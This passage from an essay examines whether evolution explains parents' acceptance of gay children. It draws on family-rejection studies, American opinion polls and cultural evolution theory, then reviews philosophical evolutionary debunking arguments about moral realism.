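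To use this change as evidence about motives, we would need to know what the parents believed about grandchildren at each stage. The pattern resembles a result of the broken-link test, since the parent hears that the expected grandchildren may not arrive, is upset for a while, and then supports the child as before. But some parents may have adapted because they learned that their child could still have a family, and others may have been relieved to find that the neighbours didn't care.

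A review, *Parental Identity and Lived Experiences when Parenting a LGBTQIA+2 Child*, describes a 2014 study in which Grafsky interviewed eight American parents whose children had come out between the ages of 14 and 21. The parents gradually came to see themselves as parents of a gay child and to imagine being a parent differently. With only eight participants, all recruited from the same place, the study can't show how common this is. The interviews suggest that accepting a child may involve giving up a particular picture of the future, which is easier to understand if the parent cared about the child all along than if the child was only a means to that future.

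Parents who join support groups or campaign for gay rights report greater improvements in their relationship with their gay child, according to the thesis *Heterosexual Parents' Gender Role Attitudes, Religious Orientation, Heterosexist Beliefs, Support Group Experiences*. The groups may help, but parents who attend them have usually already decided that they want the relationship to improve.

### Rejection and suicide attempts

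In a study published in 2009, Caitlin Ryan and colleagues asked 224 white and Latino lesbian, gay and bisexual adults aged 21 to 25 how their families had treated them as teenagers because of their orientation. Those from highly rejecting families had 8.4 times the odds of having attempted suicide and 5.9 times the odds of serious depression, compared with those whose families had rejected them little or not at all.

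When an outcome is common, multiplying its odds by 8.4 multiplies its probability by much less. If 20% of the less rejected group had attempted suicide, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 8.4 gives 2.1 to 1, or a probability of about 68%. A person in the highly rejected group would then be about 3.4 times as likely to have made an attempt, which is still a terrible difference.

The study can't establish how much of this the rejection caused. People who are depressed may remember their parents as harsher than they were, and a family that rejects a gay child may also be violent or unhappy in other ways. But later research also links low family support to worse mental health and a weaker sense of belonging at school.

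MDedge's *Parental attitudes to kids' sexual orientation* reports a newer finding that people whose parents had wavered between acceptance and rejection had more symptoms than those whose parents had been consistently accepting or consistently rejecting. Mr Verdun, who presented the research, had expected people whose parents became more supportive over time to do well. Perhaps it is harder to live with a parent whose affection might disappear again than to give up on one who never offers any. The result doesn't show that steady rejection is harmless, because it describes people at only one point in time, and some who had been rejected may have recovered after leaving home.

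These harms affect how many grandchildren a parent has, because a child who dies young has no children and can't help a sister raise hers. But if a son would have had only 0.3 children on average, as in the invented cases, a rise of two percentage points in his risk of early death would reduce his parent's expected number of grandchildren by only 0.006, plus a small amount for the help he could no longer give his sister. A parent who wanted only descendants would have little reason to worry about such a risk. Most parents would be horrified by it, which is much easier to explain if they care whether their son lives.

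### Experiments that would explain acceptance

Most of this research is about why parents reject gay children. It measures negative attitudes, distress and harsh reactions, and counts parents who show little of this as accepting. A theory that explains why some parents are disappointed may not explain why others drive across the country to meet a son's boyfriend. DelPriore's experiments show that hope of grandchildren can make parents more favourable, but parents who accept a child without that hope are harder for the motive claim to explain.

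A larger version of those experiments could at least separate the possible reasons for the effect by randomly giving parents one of four articles or the one about tomatoes. The table shows which articles should make parents more favourable than the tomato article does, depending on what matters to them.

| Article | Genetic descendants | Grandchildren, related or not | The child's happiness | Familiarity with gay people |
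|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility treatment for same-sex couples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption by same-sex couples | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Happy same-sex couples without children | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gay people at work, with nothing about their home lives | No | No | No | Yes |

Real parents probably have several of these concerns, so the differences between the articles would be more informative than any one result. If fertility treatment improved attitudes more than adoption did, for example, the difference might reflect a wish for genetic descendants. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations would take roughly 2 × 7.84 / d² parents per article, where 7.84 comes from the same standards as in the example of the two foods. If d is 0.1, this is about 1,570 parents per article, nearly ten times as many as in the experiment with mothers.

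Lesbian couples who use a sperm donor offer another comparison that doesn't rely on imagined reactions. Usually only one of the women is genetically related to the baby, so only her parents gain a genetic grandchild. Researchers could compare how much each woman's support from her parents changes after the birth. They would need to account for the possibility that the woman who gave birth wants her own mother around more.

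Researchers would have to follow families for decades to compare parents whose gay children have children with parents whose gay children don't. By age 45, some of the gay children will have become parents, and most of the others will be unlikely to. Researchers should ask the parents about their hopes every few years, since a father who still expects a grandchild hasn't yet had to face not having one.

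A quicker experiment could involve parents who are struggling to accept a gay child. Half would first learn how same-sex couples can have children, and the other half would first learn how rejection can harm a child's health. All of them would eventually get both sets of information. If the information about health changed how parents treated the child over the following months more than the information about having children did, even among parents who expected no grandchildren, it would be hard to argue that they had wanted only descendants.

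## Values that change faster than genes

In December 1985, the Los Angeles Times asked American adults how they would react to having a gay or lesbian child, and 64% said they would be very upset. By January 2024, 14% said this, and half said they wouldn't be upset at all, according to NORC's *Gay and Lesbian People Experience Greater Acceptance Today Than 1985* (2024). Anyone who holds the strong origin claim, that selection fully explains people's values, has to explain how the answers changed so much in 38 years.

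The polls asked about distress rather than acceptance. The question was also hypothetical for most people, and NORC updated some of the 1985 wording. But NORC's margin of error was about four percentage points, far smaller than the 50-point fall.

Many of the people who would have been upset in 1985 later changed their minds. According to Pew Research Center, 89% of adults in 1985 said they would be at least somewhat upset. By 2015, only 47% of Baby Boomers (born 1946–64) and 55% of the generation before them (born 1928–45) said so. These two generations made up roughly two-thirds of American adults in 1985, so even if they included everyone who didn't say they would be upset, more than 80% of their members must have said they would be. Selection can't explain why someone feels differently at 60 than at 30, because it doesn't change the genes a person was born with.

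Attitudes can also move back. In 2001, 40% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable. The figure reached 71% in 2022, fell to 64% the next year and was 62% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The difference between 64% and 62% could easily be chance, but the last four readings have all been well below the peak.

### How much selection it would take

A defender of the strong origin claim might say that Americans in 2024 had inherited more accepting dispositions than Americans in 1985. We can estimate how strong selection would have to be for this to be true.

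Suppose that how upset people would be follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that everyone beyond a fixed point on the scale says "very upset". That point lies 0.36 standard deviations below the average when 64% of people are beyond it, and 1.08 above when 14% are, so the average must have moved by 1.44 standard deviations. If parents are 27 on average when a child is born, 38 years is about 1.4 generations, which makes the change about 1.03 standard deviations per generation.

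The breeders' equation, R = h² × S, tells us how much more accepting than average the parents would have to be. It requires an estimate of heritability, h². One comes from Verweij, Shekar and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Individual Differences in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality*, who analysed the answers of 4,688 Australian twins to ten statements, such as whether gay men should be allowed to teach in schools. Identical twins gave more similar answers than fraternal twins did, which suggests that genes make some difference. The researchers attributed 36% of the variation to genes and 18% to the environment that twins share, though they thought that nearly all of this 18% might really be genetic as well. With a heritability of 0.4,

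S = R / h² = 1.03 / 0.4 ≈ 2.6

The parents of each generation would have had to be 2.6 standard deviations more accepting than the average person their age, as would happen if only about the most accepting 1% of people had children. If the heritability were 0.54, which counts all of the twins' shared environment as genetic, that share would rise to 7%. Even if genes explained all the differences between people, nearly two-thirds of Americans, the least accepting ones, would have had to remain childless.

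Heritability describes the differences between people in one population at one time, so the twin study does not suggest that attitudes are hard to change. If every Australian had got to know a gay neighbour, the average attitude might have shifted a lot while the differences between people remained equally heritable.

Americans who oppose same-sex marriage have tended to have more children than those who accept it. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, used surveys of about 12,000 American adults from 2004 to 2018. Opposition was 2.3 percentage points higher for each additional sibling a person had, and it was also higher among people who had more children themselves. Most of the link with siblings disappeared when the researchers adjusted for religion and education.

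Differences in family size can change how common an opinion is in the next generation. Suppose ten couples have one child each and ten couples have four each. If 20% of the only children and 40% of those with siblings grow up to oppose same-sex marriage, 36% of all the children will oppose it. If each family counted equally, the figure would be 30%. Vogl and Freese reweighted their sample to count families equally, and estimated that differences in family size had raised the number of opponents in 2018 from 46.9 million to 54.8 million. They call this effect natural selection on a cultural trait, since it works even if children get their opinions from their parents' conversation rather than their genes. Fieder and Huber drew a similar conclusion from large European surveys in *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*.

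Despite this, opposition to same-sex marriage in the American surveys fell from 58% in 2004 to 25% in 2018, about equally among people from large and small families. Whatever made Americans more accepting outweighed the effect of who was having children.

### Minds that adjust to conditions

Genetic change can't explain the shift in these figures. But selection may have given people attitudes that vary with their circumstances, just as it gave pale skin the ability to darken after two weeks of strong sun without any genetic change.

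In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell propose something similar for moral attitudes. They think people who detect signs of threat from other groups while growing up develop a morality that excludes outsiders. In a later book they call inclusive morality a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of our evolutionary past. On this view, Americans might have become more accepting because their lives became safer.

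If defenders of this reply say only that people adjust to conditions, they can explain the rise to 71% and the fall to 62% equally well, and could have explained the opposite changes too. To make the reply testable, they have to say in advance which conditions matter, at what age people respond to them, how quickly, and in which direction. They also need a reason to think that this response would have given our ancestors more descendants.

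Some versions of the evolutionary explanation look doubtful. If childhood conditions alone shaped attitudes, people who were adults in 1985 should have kept the attitudes they had then. Another version attributes hostility to gay men to an evolved fear of infection, which would presumably ease as people became healthier. But *Does it mean more positive or more negative?* cites research that linked this hostility to disgust about sex and not to disgust about disease.

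The recent decline is a problem for the idea that people respond to general hardship or danger, because rising prices or a more dangerous world should have affected Democrats too. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Republicans who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points after 2022, to 35%. Among independents it fell by eight points, to 64%. Gallup reported a new high of 86% among Democrats in 2025, and their share was 81% a year later, about the same as in 2022.

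A defender could answer that Republicans *felt* more threatened. This is possible, and Buchanan and Powell allow that believing conditions are harsh may have the same effect as harsh conditions. But to support this answer, researchers would have to measure people's sense of threat separately and show that it rose before acceptance fell. Many Republicans may simply have followed their leaders, since Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes.

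The prospect of grandchildren might also explain the change, since parents in DelPriore's experiments became more favourable after reading about fertility treatment. If this were the main cause, Republicans should have become more doubtful after 2022 that gay people could have children, but I know of no evidence that they did.

People very plausibly respond to the opinions of those around them, and selection may well have favoured this, because someone who ignores what everyone else thinks can end up without friends or help. But this would explain why people conform, not which attitudes they conform to. The flexible-response reply could justify the word "fully" only if selection had fixed which attitude goes with which conditions, as it has fixed that skin darkens in the sun.

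### Inglehart on fertility and choice

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, argued in *Cultural Evolution* (2018) that for most of history, so many children died that a society needed a very high birth rate to maintain its numbers. The societies that lasted tended to have what he called pro-fertility norms, which kept women at home as mothers and condemned divorce, abortion and homosexuality. In his theory, once nearly all children survive and people can take food and safety for granted, these norms lose their purpose, and people gradually replace them with norms of individual choice.

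Inglehart measured this shift partly with survey questions that ask people to rate, from 1 to 10, how justifiable they find homosexuality, abortion and divorce. People in rich, secure countries generally gave higher ratings than people in poor ones, and in many rich countries the young gave higher ratings than the old. He thought people form their basic values while growing up and seldom change them much afterwards. Norms should therefore lag decades behind living conditions. If children became secure in 1950, most adults would not have grown up secure until about the 1990s. In 2017, he and two colleagues argued that norms about sex and gender had recently begun to change faster than this. Once enough people accept a new norm, the wish to fit in, which had slowed its spread, begins to speed it up.

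The American polls fit this combination of slow and fast change fairly well. A little under half of adults in 2015 had already been adults in 1985. Suppose 89% of that older group would still have been upset to have a gay child. Among younger adults, 29% of Millennials and 36% of Generation X told Pew Research Center they would be upset. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all adults would have been upset in 2015. The actual share was at most 43%, because 57% said they would not be upset. New generations can therefore explain about two-thirds of the fall since 1985, and people changing their minds must explain the rest.

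Other evidence fits less well. Inglehart's theory treats attitudes to abortion and homosexuality as parts of the same shift, but Vogl and Freese found that American opposition to abortion hardly changed between 2004 and 2018, while opposition to same-sex marriage more than halved. The latest polls are also hard to interpret. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the share of Americans who find birth control morally acceptable dropped to 83% in 2026, the lowest since Gallup first asked in 2012. The drop could reflect either a return of pro-fertility norms or a general rise in disapproval. A general rise would also explain why approval fell for having a baby outside marriage, gambling and cloning animals, the last two of which have nothing to do with the birth rate.

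Secure countries also differ from insecure ones in education, religion and much else, so comparing countries can't show that security is what changes people's norms.

### Culture as a second kind of selection

According to Inglehart's theory, some norms lasted because societies that had them maintained their populations. People learned these norms from each other, so the theory doesn't require any change in genes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had developed a general theory of such processes in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Ideas vary, pass from one person to another, and differ in how far they spread, as genes do, but they can also pass between friends, from teachers to pupils, or from a singer to a large audience.

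People can't test every idea, so they tend to copy what is common and what successful or admired people do. Buchanan and Powell explain in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that, on this theory, these habits usually help people acquire useful skills but also let harmful practices spread. Boyd and Richerson thought a preference for small families might spread this way, because people with few children have more time to become teachers or managers, whom others then imitate.

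A simple model shows how a norm can spread while reducing the number of children its holders have. Suppose that a share p of adults hold a small-family norm and raise 0.8 children each, while everyone else raises 1.2 (each child counts as half for each parent). Couples agree with each other, and children start with their parents' view. The share of children who grow up with the norm is

b = 0.8p / (0.8p + 1.2(1 − p))

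A proportion c of the other children adopt the norm later, from friends or teachers. The share of the next generation who hold it is then

b + c(1 − b)

If half of the adults hold the norm, only 40% of the children grow up with it. But if 30% of the other children adopt it, 58% of the next generation will hold it, and at these rates it will keep spreading until 90% of people hold it. Meanwhile, any gene variants that were more common among the first people to hold the norm will become rarer.

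These numbers are invented, but attitudes to same-sex marriage followed the same pattern between 2004 and 2018. Opponents were having more children, but opposition still fell because so many people changed their minds.

Selection probably produced the habit of copying, as a defender of the strong origin claim might point out. But two people with the same habit can learn opposite attitudes to a gay son, and to explain the difference we have to know whom each of them copied.

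### Why moral concern has widened

Buchanan and Powell argue that selection also fails to explain a much broader change in morality. According to the standard evolutionary account, morality helped the members of a group cooperate with each other and compete with other groups. We would therefore expect people to care mainly about those who can help or harm them. Yet many people now think that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, that foreigners have human rights, and that severely disabled people are entitled to support even if they can never repay it. People also act on these beliefs, since governments spend a good deal of money enforcing laws based on them.

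Buchanan and Powell consider several ways selection might explain inclusive morality. The simplest is that it raised our ancestors' fitness. They think this very unlikely, because a group that refused to exploit animals would have gone without meat, skins and labour, and one that gave its enemies rights would have been at a disadvantage in war. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that wider concern may have become useful more recently, because the poor and oppressed now have better means of violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell reply that the poor still bear most of the harm from global inequality, and that farm animals can't retaliate.

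Inclusive morality might instead be a side effect of something that selection favoured. Female spotted hyenas, for example, have a very large clitoris, which some biologists explain as a side effect of the hormones that make them aggressive. But a side effect should appear along with its cause, and people seem to have had the relevant mental capacities for tens of thousands of years before inclusive morality became common. Many people who have those capacities still don't accept it. Since everyone shares the capacities, they can't explain why some people are more inclusive than others.

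A third possibility is that an old instinct is responding to new conditions, as in the kibbutz. Our ancestors felt sympathy for people they could see suffering, who were usually relatives or allies, and television now shows us suffering strangers. Buchanan and Powell doubt this can be the main explanation, because being close to people doesn't reliably produce sympathy for them. In the Rwandan genocide, for example, many killers used machetes against their own neighbours.

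They also consider cultural copying. A tendency to conform can explain why people adopt an inclusive norm that is already common, but not how it became common or why people found it persuasive. They conclude that any good explanation must include people's ability to reflect on and revise their moral norms, even when doing so lowers fitness. Whether the revised norms are better justified than the old ones is a separate question.

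This last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that reason would lead people to extend their sympathy from the tribe to the nation and then to everyone. Buchanan and Powell object that the ability to reason makes wider concern possible without making it likely, and doesn't explain why such concern developed in some societies and not in others. An ability to revise norms has the same problem, unless we know when people will use it and what they will decide. Buchanan and Powell admit that there is not yet a good account of this, and try to supply one by proposing that people become more inclusive when they feel safe.

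But that idea partly undermines their argument about by-products. They concede that a by-product can appear long after its cause if it also needs some change in the environment, but say that nobody has identified one. Greater safety could be that change. A defender of selection could then argue that people evolved to be hostile when threatened, and that inclusive morality is what remains when the threat has gone. I think this would explain a decline in hostility to foreigners better than it would explain laws against cruelty to animals, because someone who feels no hostility to pigs may still not care how they die.

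The philosopher Hanno Sauer makes a different objection. Buchanan and Powell's main opponents are evolutionary conservatives, who think our inherited psychology makes some kinds of moral progress unrealistic. Sauer argues that if inclusive morality survives only in safe and prosperous conditions, the conservatives are right about the places where people need it most. He may be right, but his objection is to Buchanan and Powell's optimism, and it doesn't show that selection explains why moral concern widened in the first place.

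A parent's acceptance of a gay child is an unusual case of this widening, because the child was never a stranger. Most parents in 1985 presumably loved their children as much as parents do now, and natural selection may explain much of that love. The main changes were in what parents believed about gay people and what they expected the neighbours to say.

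## Whether an evolutionary origin undermines a moral belief

A mother who thought in 1985 that homosexuality was wrong, and in 2024 thought it wasn't, was presumably mistaken at one of those times. We can't tell which just from knowing why she changed her mind. Some philosophers nevertheless think that the history of a moral belief can show that nobody is justified in holding it. They argue that natural selection gave people many of their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, which is not evidence that they are true. If they are right, their argument supports one version of the authority claim, that human values, because of their origin, deserve no deference.

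### When a cause discredits a belief

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It has two premises, which Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth, roughly, if what it leads people to believe depends on what is true. Probability theory shows why this matters. When someone comes to believe something, the odds that it is true become

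odds before × P(belief | true) / P(belief | false)

Suppose a traveller reaches a fork and has no idea which road leads to the village, so the odds that it is the left one are 1 to 1. If she believes a local who is right nine times out of ten and says to go left, the odds become 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If she lets a coin decide, she is as likely to end up believing in the left road when the village lies to the right as when it lies to the left, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. A traveller who felt sure of the left road and then remembered that she had chosen it by tossing a coin should stop feeling sure, but she shouldn't conclude that the village lies to the right.

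This reasoning is easily confused with the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is true, it doesn't refute Marx, because he gave reasons for his views that anyone can examine. The disease might only have drawn his attention to something he then found good reasons to believe. A debunker therefore has to show that an irrelevant process explains the belief so completely that it leaves no room for a process that tracks the truth. Finding some irrelevant factor in the belief's history isn't enough. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on the theory of relativity.

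Debunking arguments matter most for beliefs that people can't support with further reasons. Someone who believes that pain is bad usually can't support this with anything more basic than its seeming obvious. If natural selection would have made it seem obvious whether or not it was true, the belief has no support left. But this doesn't show that the belief is false. Kahane describes a doting mother who would think her son's behavior admirable whatever he did, so her admiration isn't evidence of whether he behaved well or badly.

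Debunkers need to claim that selection affected moral beliefs differently from beliefs about cliffs and predators. An ancestor who misjudged the edge of a cliff was likely to fall off it, so selection favoured fairly accurate eyesight. Debunkers say there is no comparable reason why selection would have favoured accurate beliefs about right and wrong. Their argument doesn't require every moral intuition to be an adaptation. If an intuition spread by chance, or as a by-product of something useful, its origin seems even less connected to whether it is true.

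### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) applied this reasoning to nearly everything people value. She argues against realism, the view that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. A realist thinks Hitler was morally depraved whatever anyone, including Hitler, might come to think.

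Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could in principle have thought that kindness calls for revenge, or that strangers' children come first, but such judgements aren't among the most deeply and widely held. She thinks people inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than full moral judgements, as a chimpanzee may feel that a threat to its young demands a response. Culture and reflection then shape these tendencies. If people had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

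A realist has to say how selection's influence relates to the independent truths about value. One option is to deny any relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. If selection had settled 20 separate yes-or-no questions about value without regard to the truth, and each answer had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting at least 15 right would be about 2%. The real chance would be lower still, because the question of what is worth doing has far more than two possible answers. Street concludes that a realist who takes this option must accept that most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken, which she finds far-fetched.

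The realist may answer that people can correct for the influence of selection by reflecting on their values. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people who reflect on one value assess it by others. A father who decides that it is wrong to favour one of his children, because they all have an equal claim to happiness, is relying on the judgement that their happiness matters. If selection distorted all the judgements that people started with, it also distorted the ones they use to make corrections.

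The realist's other option is to say that selection tracked the truth about value. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured people for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, which she calls the adaptive link account. According to this account, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. The judgement connected a situation with a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface. It would have worked just as well if there had been no independent truths about value.

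The simpler hypothesis also explains more. Knowing about a fire helps because the fire can burn you, but the realist has to explain why it would help to know an independent truth about value, which can't physically harm anyone. People also tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. This is easy to explain if helping one's own group helped spread one's genes, but if the judgement is false, selection can't have favoured it for being true.

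Some realists reply that goodness is identical to some natural fact, as water is to H₂O. If being bad for someone consists partly in causing them suffering, for example, we may well have evolved the ability to recognise when something is bad for someone. Street thinks the problem remains, because the realist still needs a reason to believe that goodness is this natural fact rather than another, and will have relied on evolved judgements about value in choosing it.

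Street's case against the tracking account is strong, because biologists can explain why parents protect their young without assuming that protecting them is right. Her case against the first option is more open to dispute, because it depends on what a realist is allowed to assume when asking how likely our moral judgements are to be true.

### Joyce's conclusion

Street finds the conclusion that people are mostly wrong about value so implausible that she thinks we should give up realism instead. She holds that what is valuable depends in some way on the attitudes of those who value it. On this view, the evolutionary history of those attitudes no longer gives us reason to think they are mostly wrong.

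The philosopher Richard Joyce starts from a similar premise but reaches a different conclusion. As Kahane explains, Joyce points out that accounts of how the human moral sense evolved never assume that anything was actually right or wrong in the ancestral environment. He also thinks that moral claims are meant to bind people regardless of what they want, so he can't avoid the problem by making morality depend on our attitudes. He concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, which doesn't mean that they are false or that people should stop talking about right and wrong. Joyce thinks that people still have reasons based on their own desires, and that these may include reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction. A father who agreed with Joyce might still say that it is wrong to disown a child, without believing it, much as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

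This compromise works only if the argument doesn't also undermine beliefs about practical reasons. Kahane observes that if all claims about reasons concern independent truths, then debunking them would also remove any justification for believing that we have a reason to adopt the fiction. We would then have no justified beliefs about what to do. The argument doesn't threaten people who don't think that values have to match independent truths. Kahane gives the example of Bernard Williams, who didn't believe in independent moral truths and so had no reason to be impressed by a proof that his values came from a process that failed to track such truths.

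### Assuming that something is good

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that a realist can accept that moral truth had no influence on selection and still explain why our moral beliefs are often right. Two things can be correlated because a third explains both, as low air pressure explains both a falling barometer and a storm. In Enoch's account, the third factor is that survival, or whatever else selection "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Creatures that valued survival were more likely to survive, so selection pushed people towards believing that survival is good. If survival is good, it is no coincidence that this belief is true.

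Other realists have built similar replies on different assumptions. Erik Wielenberg starts from the claim that people have rights, and Knut Skarsaune points out that if pain is bad, selection would have led us to the truth by making us avoid it. Philosophers call these replies third-factor accounts.

All of them start from a moral assumption, and such assumptions are what the debunker has questioned. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, quotes Street's complaint that this is "trivially question-begging". Imagine a man who learns that a careless hypnotist made him believe that Rutherford Hayes was the twentieth president of the United States. He can't reassure himself by reasoning that Hayes was the twentieth president, so the hypnotist must luckily have implanted a truth. (Hayes was the nineteenth.)

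Creatures with very different values could give the same reply. Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could assume that the good of the hive is what matters, note that selection had favoured devotion to the hive, and conclude that their moral beliefs were reliable. So having a third-factor account doesn't help us find out whether our moral beliefs are more reliable than theirs.

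Some philosophers defend a certain amount of circularity. One defence relies on externalism, the view that a belief can be justified because it came from a reliable source, even if the believer can't independently show that the source is reliable. Klenk argues in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* that even if externalism is true, moral realists don't meet the conditions for using this defence.

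Vavova agrees that relying on a belief to vindicate itself is suspicious, but thinks that Street's demand for independent support would undermine far more than morality. Street's argument uses the principle that we can't rationally keep a belief unless we have good reason to think it true, where a good reason must not assume anything in question. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if all our senses are in question, the principle requires us to set aside everything we know through them, which leaves nothing to check them with. We would also lose all our evidence for evolution. The principle therefore leads to doubt about everything, whether or not evolution shaped our beliefs.

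A debunker would do better with a more modest principle, that we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think it mistaken. The debunker then needs to show that the moral beliefs selection favoured probably differ from the true ones. But we can't judge that without some idea of which moral beliefs are true. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we can't tell whether the belief that we should look after our children is mistaken. If we keep some of them, such as the belief that suffering is bad, then selection seems to have led us to the truth at least sometimes.

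Debunkers can answer that morality still differs from perception. When we use our senses to study how eyes evolved, we learn that they evolved partly because they gave our ancestors accurate information. When we study how moral judgement evolved, we don't learn anything similar unless we add a moral assumption. This difference is real, but it is not clear that it should make us give up our moral beliefs, since it may only show that biologists don't study what is right. Vavova's reply does succeed against the demand that we justify all our moral beliefs at once without relying on any of them. It protects a particular belief much less when we have other moral beliefs to judge it by. For example, someone who believes that strangers' suffering matters can ask whether an evolved suspicion of outsiders has led them to ignore it.

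Another objection is that debunking arguments are circular. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, a paper in the journal *Ratio*, argues that debunkers have to rely on metaphysical or theoretical assumptions about knowledge that already settle the dispute against the realist.

### How much selection explains

Street presents her evolutionary claims as speculation and asks what would follow if they were roughly correct. She says selection has "saturated" our system of values. Kahane asks whether she means all, most or only many of our judgements about value. If she means only many, and we can tell roughly which, we should lose some confidence in those and keep the rest. He adds that values vary so much between and within cultures that a straightforward evolutionary explanation of all of them is extremely implausible.

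A debunker who says that culture built on distorted foundations without repairing them is making a further claim about history, which needs its own support. The 2017 paper *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Selection may explain why people can count, but to explain why a mathematician believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers, we have to mention that she understood a proof. Similarly, people might have come to believe that slavery is wrong partly because they recognised good reasons to oppose it.

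The comparison with mathematics doesn't show that this happened, since mathematicians can check each other's proofs, whereas people who disagree about morality often can't agree on what would count as a check. But a debunker still has to rule it out. Describing how selection could have produced a capacity for moral thought isn't enough, because people can use that capacity to reach conclusions that selection never favoured, as they apparently have about cruelty to animals.

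Researchers don't agree on how the capacity evolved. *Questioning origins*, a paper from 2025, reports that some emphasise caring behaviour, while others emphasise guilt and shame, or the ability to pursue a goal jointly. It argues that these disagreements are partly ethical, because researchers with different views of what morality is will look for the origins of different things. For example, someone who thinks morality is mainly about kindness may regard a mother ape's care for her infant as its beginning, while someone who thinks it is mainly about obligations may not. If the paper is right, a debunker can't simply use scientists' history of morality to settle a dispute about ethics.

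The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* gives the natural reply that moral judgements were beneficial because they stabilised social life and motivated costly cooperation, whether or not they were true. Kahane similarly holds that it doesn't matter which evolutionary story is right, as long as one of them is. This is a fair reply to uncertainty about details, but the choice of story affects how many beliefs the debunker can explain. A story about care might explain a belief in duties to one's children but not a belief in the rights of foreigners. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues for this reason that the empirical details matter, though he thinks that realists who simply deny the evolutionary premise can still face an empirical challenge.

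In a doctoral dissertation, Guzmán (2026) argues that even if the debunkers are right about our origins, the challenge this raises is narrower than they claim.

### Debunking favouritism

Some philosophers use debunking arguments against particular moral beliefs and hope to keep others. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that selection gave people a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, because such violence is ancient, but no comparable aversion to killing with modern machinery. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argues that the age of a method of killing doesn't matter morally, so we shouldn't trust the intuition.

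The most ambitious use of this strategy concerns a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick left unsolved. He thought two principles were equally reasonable. According to egoism, a person's only reason to do anything is to promote their own good. According to universal benevolence, each person's good is as important as anyone else's. Since these principles often conflict, Sidgwick feared that practical reason contradicted itself.

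De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution can settle the matter in favour of impartiality. Selection readily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but it doesn't seem to explain why anyone would believe in universal benevolence. By Hamilton's rule, selection works against sacrificing one's own fitness to help a stranger, unless the stranger is likely to return the favour. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people arrive at the impartial principle by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but people can also use it to discover truths that don't help them survive. If this is right, the evolutionary explanation undermines a parent's belief that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, but not her belief that both children's happiness matters equally.

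Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. It can guide us only if we add a belief such as that suffering is bad, and this belief has one of the clearest evolutionary explanations. Street asks us to imagine the reproductive prospects of a creature that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to debunk the belief that we should favour our own children, it should also debunk the belief that suffering is bad. We would then know only that if anything is good for people, we should care about it impartially.

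De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't easily avoid this by denying that selection shaped beliefs about well-being, because their own explanation of favouritism requires that it did. A disposition to put one's children first affects what a parent does only when combined with some idea of what is good for them. A parent who put her children first but thought hunger was good for them would have underfed them, and so would have had few grandchildren. Selection must therefore have favoured the disposition together with certain beliefs about what is good for children.

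They suggest that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being equally, this merely leaves us where we started, with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one theory to another. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is so great, and then learn that they all admire him because they were brainwashed. The cult members shouldn't just go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

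Kahane argues that the ways of defending the belief that suffering is bad also support the belief that we may favour our own children. We could say that the first belief survives rational reflection, but many people will say the same about the second. If a third-factor account may assume that pain is bad, another may assume that parents have special duties. And if we abandon realism, the evolutionary argument has no force against either belief.

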